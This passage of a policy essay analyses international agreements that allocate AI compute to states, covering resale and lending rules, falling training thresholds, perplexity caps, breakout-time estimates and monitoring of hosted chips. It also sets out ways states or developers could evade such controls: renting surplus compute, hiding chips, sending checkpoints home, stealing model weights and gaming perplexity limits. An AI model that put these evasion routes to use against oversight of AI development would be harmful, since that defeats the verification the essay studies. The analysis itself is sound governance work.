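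A rule requiring the pooled chips to be kept at separate sites would be less restrictive and would hardly affect public services. Astral Codex Ten reports that the largest successful training run across multiple sites reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. The rule would become less useful if engineers got better at training models across distant sites.

Under the population rule, State A would get 800,000 H100-equivalents but need only 100,000 at 2025 levels of chatbot use. At $2 an hour each, the other 700,000 would rent for about $12 billion a year, more than 1% of A's GDP. A would have a strong incentive to sell this surplus computing power, and the best customers would probably be AI companies in the country that supplied the chips. It would be simpler for that country to keep the chips and pay A the money.

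Sales could also undermine a research cap. Dean and Larsen list external compute among the ways a company might evade their system. A developer could do its permitted 20% of research at home, then rent A's surplus without reporting that use.

Plan A would make buyers of AI chips get government permission before reselling them. An agreement could also require permission to resell hours of compute, and count every hour that a company rents toward that company's research cap. These rules would make sales slower and less profitable. If permission were too hard to get, country A might leave hundreds of thousands of chips idle while other countries didn't have enough compute.

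A regulated market might waste less computing power. Plan A suggests cap-and-trade, in which a government fixes a total and lets people trade permits within it, but only for consumer chips, and only if production of those chips is heading for about twice the present level. National shares could work the same way, with states trading inference hours through a public registry but keeping their own permission to train. A government short of money might sell hours that its hospitals need, so the agreement might limit sales to a fraction of each year's allocation. This limit would protect the hospitals, but it would also make the allocation less valuable to the government that signed.

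Lending needs similar rules. If state C lent B its 40,000 chips for a year and B repaid the loan by lending C 40,000 the next year, C would have 80,000 chips that year and could exceed a cap meant for 40,000. Counting borrowed chips toward the borrower's cap would prevent this, but a state already at its cap could then never borrow, even in an emergency.

### When the limits have to come down

Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed limit on training gradually permits more dangerous models. Miotti's treaty would have members review the limit at least once a year, with the expectation that they will need to lower it. If efficiency improves by a factor of *e* each year, a limit *L* that is meant to hold capability constant becomes

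limit after *t* years = *L* / *e*^*t*

If efficiency tripled every year, an illustrative rate, the ban's threshold would fall from 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. C wouldn't necessarily lose anything, because it could train an equally good medical model with a twenty-seventh of the compute and use the computing time it saved to run the model for more patients. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* finds that rising efficiency, from better methods and cheaper hardware, lets more actors reach a given level of capability and each actor reach a higher one. Under a falling limit, C could run its model more but couldn't use the efficiency gains to train a better one.

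The smaller limits would become much more intrusive. Sixteen H100s would reach the lowered threshold for the ban in less than eight weeks instead of four years. To restore the four-year margin, the agreement would have to limit unmonitored sites to less than one H100. The approval threshold would fall from 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which a student with one H100 could reach in nine days.

The efficiency gains may also be smaller for the states that need them most. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a method improves efficiency 4-fold at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1-fold at 10^20. If regulators cut every threshold to a quarter to offset the 4-fold gain, a small project would lose three-quarters of its allowance and gain almost no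 efficiency in return. Regulators could avoid this by measuring efficiency separately at different sizes, but they would need test runs and agreement on what to test.

Existing models need a rule too. Because Miotti's ban covers use, lowering the limit could make a hospital's model illegal years after the ministry trained it with permission. Exempting older models would protect the hospital but give every state a reason to train as much as possible just before each review.

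Another approach is to slow research into better AI methods, so that the limits can fall more slowly. Scher and colleagues would restrict this research by law, and Plan A would also try to slow it. In the discussion of Plan A, a critic called for penalties on sharing new findings, and a co-author of the plan replied that this would make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. Slowing research could also hurt states with fixed allocations. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of running AI falls about 40-fold a year. If research restrictions slowed that fall, C's 40,000 H100-equivalents would serve fewer people than its government had expected.

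OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A limit on perplexity applies to the result of training, so regulators wouldn't have to tighten it each time someone found a more efficient way to train. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help but that developers could game it. For example, a very capable model built never to use the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and could pass as a weak one. Lorica reports Anthropic's objection that developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover.

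Testing models from forgoing states would also require choosing which text to use. A model that C trained mainly on its own language might predict English poorly, and so pass a test on English text even if it was very capable. Testing it in C's language would require a separate limit, since perplexity scores in different languages aren't directly comparable.

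## How quickly could a state turn its share into a frontier model?

Limits on training restrain a state only while it obeys them. State C might keep its promise for years, then use all 40,000 of its H100-equivalents to train a forbidden model. How long others would have to react depends mainly on how much computing the model needs and how fast the chips are.

### The minimum computing time

Let *F* be the FLOP that the training run needs, *n* the number of chips, *s* each chip's top speed in operations per second, and *u* the utilization, which is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. Then

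minimum computing time = *F* / (*n* × *s* × *u*)

Suppose the training run needs 10^26 FLOP, each chip can do 10^15 operations a second (roughly an H100's 16-bit speed), and utilization is 40%. The run then takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so 100,000 chips would finish it in about 29 days. Under the population rule, which gave A 800,000 H100-equivalents, B 160,000 and C 40,000, A would need about 4 days, B 18 and C 72.

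Different assumptions about the hardware could easily halve these times. For their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. C would then need 29 days instead of 72. Both figures assume that C diverts every chip from its hospitals and tax offices. If it diverted only half the chips, the run would take twice as long but attract less attention.

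### How much compute does a frontier model need?

Developers usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company now wants regulators to lower their threshold for large developers' models from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. C could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in a week.

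A newcomer would probably need more compute than Anthropic for the same result, since Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, which may be the best models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest Claude models could still have used more than 10^26. He assumes 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027.

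| Size of run in FLOP | A, with 800,000 | B, with 160,000 | C, with 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 9 hours | 2 days | 7 days |
| 10^26 | 4 days | 18 days | 72 days |
| 3 × 10^26 | 11 days | 54 days | 7 months |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | 54 days | 9 months | 3 years |

If Nesov is right, C could match most of 2026's models within a few months but would need years to match the largest model of 2027.

### How fast the requirement falls

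The table assumes today's training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. (Anson Ho is not the Ho who proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative.) They used scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, to place 179 models on a single scale, then assumed that

capability = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*

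Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

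At that rate, C's 72 days would fall to 12 after one year and to 2 days after two years. A's four days would fall to about 14 hours after one year.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama families gave quite different values of *k*, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. A year from now, C's run could therefore take anything from 72 days to 35 hours. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of threefold a year, which would give 24 days. It also adds a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in the computing power a dollar buys, bringing the combined rate to about fourfold a year. An earlier projection by the American think tank CNAS, that the cost of training to a given capability would fall a thousandfold in five years, is based on the same rate. C's allocation is in H100-equivalents, which already account for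 chip speed, so only better methods would shorten its run.

A state that broke out of the agreement would be following developers who had already reached the same level, and followers may improve faster than leaders. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute followers need to match a given level of capability falls sixtyfold each year. A reply objects that this result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could match those models with much less compute because the originals were wasteful, so the sixtyfold figure is a poor guide to how much compute the state would need to match an efficient model.

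All these rates describe a fixed level of capability, but the frontier moves. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, a developer with the same training compute every year would have gained about 0.3 points of capability a year from better methods, while the frontier rose by 0.55. C could therefore need less time each year to reach any given level and still fall further behind the leaders. That would satisfy a supplier who mainly wanted to stay ahead of C, but not one who feared that a model of a certain capability could help someone make a biological weapon, because C would get closer to that capability every year. If an agreement stopped frontier development everywhere, C would also be catching up with the leaders, because the frontier would no longer move.

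### The one-year standard from the Iran deal

The one-year margin in the 2015 nuclear deal was meant to give other governments time to notice and respond if Iran headed for a bomb. Turned round, the formula gives the largest allocation that would meet the same standard for AI. If *T* is the required breakout time,

largest allocation = *F* / (*T* × *s* × *u*)

For a run of 10^26 FLOP and a breakout time of one year, the limit is about 8,000 H100-equivalents. C's allocation is five times that limit and A's is a hundred times. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the limit falls to about 1,300 after one year, 220 after two and 37 after three. The third-year limit would be close to the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would allow at a site without inspectors.

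The later numbers are the least reliable, because many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models of up to 10^19 FLOP with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, they total 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year. A breakout run would be far larger than these experiments, but a forecast that a few dozen chips would be enough for one by 2029 assumes that sixfold gains continue as the run gets smaller, and they may not.

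Even a true one-year limit would give less than a year's warning, because a state could legally wait for methods to improve before starting its run. With 8,000 chips and sixfold progress per year, it would finish soonest by waiting four months. The run would then take less than seven months, which is all the time inspectors would have to detect it.

*AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on LessWrong that applies the Iranian standard to AI, argues for a target of two to three years. It argues that estimates of AI progress are so uncertain that governments should aim for three years to be confident of getting one. A three-year target would allow about 2,600 chips, but a state that chose the best moment to start could still have its model after 18 months.

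The essay also proposes changing the limits as circumstances change. If someone published a model more capable than the agreement permitted, everyone's maximum number of chips would fall, because everyone could start from a better model. That works for a cap but conflicts with an allocation, because someone else's violation would reduce the number of chips C had been promised. The essay's alternative is to destroy the most capable permitted models. C could then keep its chips, but it might have to run its hospitals on an older model.

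A supplier can't solve the breakout problem by adjusting the size of the share. At 2025 levels of chatbot use, 8,000 H100-equivalents would serve about 8 million people, which isn't quite enough for C and less than a tenth of what A needs. A year later, the supplier would have to ask for five-sixths of the chips back. Running a model also takes less compute each year, so the remaining 1,300 chips might still provide the same services. But few governments would give up frontier AI for an allocation that shrank while everyone else's compute grew. An offer large enough to attract them would also be large enough for a breakout within weeks or months, unless something else delayed the training run or someone could stop it.

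### What would slow a state down

The formula counts only the final training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists about 400 open research questions, including how long an actor would take to reach a given capability. That time depends on several things besides chips.

One is experiments. Before a large run, developers test many ideas on smaller models to find out which ones work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

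research progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

OpenAI used around 850,000 H100-equivalents for research and training at the end of 2025. If C had equally good researchers but only 40,000 chips for them, they would progress about a quarter as fast under the model. But C wouldn't need to repeat published work, and some valuable research takes very little compute. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), developing FlashAttention, a widely used way to speed up a central step in language models, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 could do that in 18 days, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not require approval for training on that scale.

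Data would be a smaller obstacle at first, because Patel and Han got their twelvefold gain from collections that anyone can download. But C wouldn't have the private data that leading developers have bought or produced, and it might find out how much those data mattered only after the training run.

Skilled people are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to frontier research. A country of 10 million might have a few dozen of them, and some may never have kept tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks. Inspectors could also interview them, and it would be a warning sign if a country's best AI engineers suddenly disappeared from its universities.

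Finally, a large training run needs fast connections between chips, because they constantly exchange results. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on this networking as a way to enforce a compute cap. If the supplier divided C's 40,000 chips into 100 groups of 400, with only slow links between the groups, each group could still run models for a hospital. But a single group would need almost 20 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which all the chips together could finish in 72 days. Sixfold progress each year would reduce that time to about three years after one year and less than seven months after two, so the supplier would have to keep making the groups smaller. Slow links would also do less to stop reinforcement learning, because separate groups can generate attempts at a task without exchanging much data.

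These obstacles don't shrink as quickly as the training run does. If C needed six months of preparation as well as the 72-day run, it would take about 250 days in total. After a year of sixfold progress, it would still take about 190 days, almost all of them for preparation. But C could do much of the preparation before it broke any rule. A ministry training medical models would collect data, test code and give engineers experience, all useful in a breakout. The time that matters to inspectors starts with the first clearly forbidden step, which might be the final run.

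### What would speed it up

A state could start from a published model. *AI breakout time* puts the best of these six to eight months behind the leading closed models. If starting from one saved C 80% of the training, training would take about 14 days instead of 72. C could also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The essay describes this as a quick and inexpensive way to get within one or two generations of the frontier, and says that Chinese companies have relied on it heavily.

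C could then improve its model with reinforcement learning, the source of much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the first stage of training accounted for 90–99% of the compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now get much of their improvement from later stages and from data that other models produce, and regulators often don't count the compute used for either. C's records could therefore show a small training run even though a foreign developer had already done most of the work.

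The formula would be irrelevant for a state that stole the weights of a frontier model, because it would need no training compute and could use its allocation to run the model the same day. Even an allocation of a few hundred chips would be useful. No limit on the size of the share can prevent this, so the agreement would also depend on how well companies in other countries guarded their models.

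AI can also do some of the research that a small country lacks the people for. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

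How much this would help C depends on whether researchers or chips hold it back more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. Tadepalli thinks the true share is under 50%, because Anthropic had good reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive. In Greenblatt's model, ten times as much research labor makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast if compute stays the same. C's limited compute would therefore still slow it down, but it would progress much faster than if it had to rely on a few dozen people.

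Once a foreign company learned of the breakout, it could cut C off from its best closed models, but C would keep any published model it had downloaded. *AI breakout time* adds that AI progress speeds up further progress, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous model should take less time than the fifth before it. If so, a state that is allowed to run better models each year gets closer to breakout even if it receives no more chips.

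### Chips at home and chips abroad

The largest safe allocation depends on how long others need to notice a training run and stop it. A breakout time of 72 days is long enough if they can do this in a week, but not if they need a year. In this table, the one-year standard comes from the Iran deal, the other response times are illustrative, and the run needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Who has to stop the run | Time to notice and stop it | Largest allocation now | Largest allocation a year later |
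|---|---|---|---|
| A host with continuous monitoring and control of the power | 2 days | 1.4 million | 240,000 |
| A host that relies on a log every two weeks | 3 weeks | 138,000 | 23,000 |
| Governments that impose sanctions on a state with chips at home | 6 months | 16,000 | 2,700 |
| Governments that want a full year, as with Iran | 1 year | 8,000 | 1,300 |

Moving the chips from the state's own territory to a closely watched site abroad would make the safe allocation about 90 times as large. C's 40,000 chips would be far too many at home, but abroad they would be acceptable for the first year with a log every two weeks. After that, the host would need faster monitoring. A's 800,000 would be acceptable abroad for the first year only with continuous monitoring, and after that they would be too many even with it.

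If the chips were on its own territory, the state could expel the inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their ways of detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones. Sanctions may hurt a government badly but still come too late, since a state that needs 72 days can finish before other countries agree on a response. The state could also hide some chips, since a secret site with 1,300 H100s would draw only about 2 megawatts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos (quoted by 龙 in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*).

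Reserved capacity abroad has weaknesses too. Engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model during a run. If C had sent one home on day 60 of 72 and the host cut the power on day 61, C would still have five-sixths of the work done and might be able to finish on its own smaller cluster. The host would have to prevent large files from leaving, or at least notice when they did. It would also have to be willing to act against a paying customer or an ally. Sastry and colleagues suggest multiparty control, in which a risky run can go ahead only if several parties approve it. The supplier and an international inspectorate could each hold one of the digital keys needed to link more than a few hundred chips, so that a friendly host couldn't approve C's run alone.

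### Can the ability to break out be reassuring?

A short breakout time is a danger, but a forgoing state might reasonably see some latent capacity, the ability to build a frontier model if it chose to, as a safeguard. It gives up frontier AI on the understanding that other states will keep their promises too. If one of them cheats, a state without chips or engineers could fall behind permanently, while one that can train its own model within months would be set back only by that long. A state with this capacity could therefore sign the agreement with less fear, and other members would gain less from cheating if they expected it to respond.

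Japan is the usual nuclear comparison. It can enrich uranium and owns tons of separated plutonium, yet it has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for half a century without building a bomb. Having the capacity to build one may make it easier for Japan to keep its promise not to, although the American commitment to defend Japan probably matters more.

How much reassurance C gets depends on who cheats. Suppose A starts a forbidden run, and C finds out three weeks later and immediately starts its own. A finishes on day 4 and C on day 93, about three months later. If frontier models greatly speed up further research, C may never catch up. Dividing the pool by population would therefore let A respond to cheating much more effectively than C could. Equal shares would remove this difference, but if both states could finish in a few weeks, each would have a reason to start first on hearing a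 rumor about the other.

The location of the chips creates a harder conflict, because keeping them in C would reassure C the most but everyone else the least. Reserved capacity in the United States would give C no way to respond if the United States cheated, because the host could switch off the chips.

As a middle option, a neutral host could release the chips for frontier training only if an international inspectorate found that another member had cheated. C could then return to frontier development but could not be the first to do so. However, the inspectorate would have to reach its finding within days. Releasing the chips would also mean responding to one forbidden program by permitting several more, which many governments that signed because they thought frontier AI dangerous would find hard to accept.

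C could instead preserve its ability to return by keeping its engineers employed on permitted research and holding about 8,000 chips at home, with the rest abroad. It would then be about a year from a frontier model, which would give its neighbors time to notice an attempt without shutting C out permanently. After a year of sixfold progress, C would be only two months away with the same chips, so it would have to move most of them abroad to keep its neighbors' trust.
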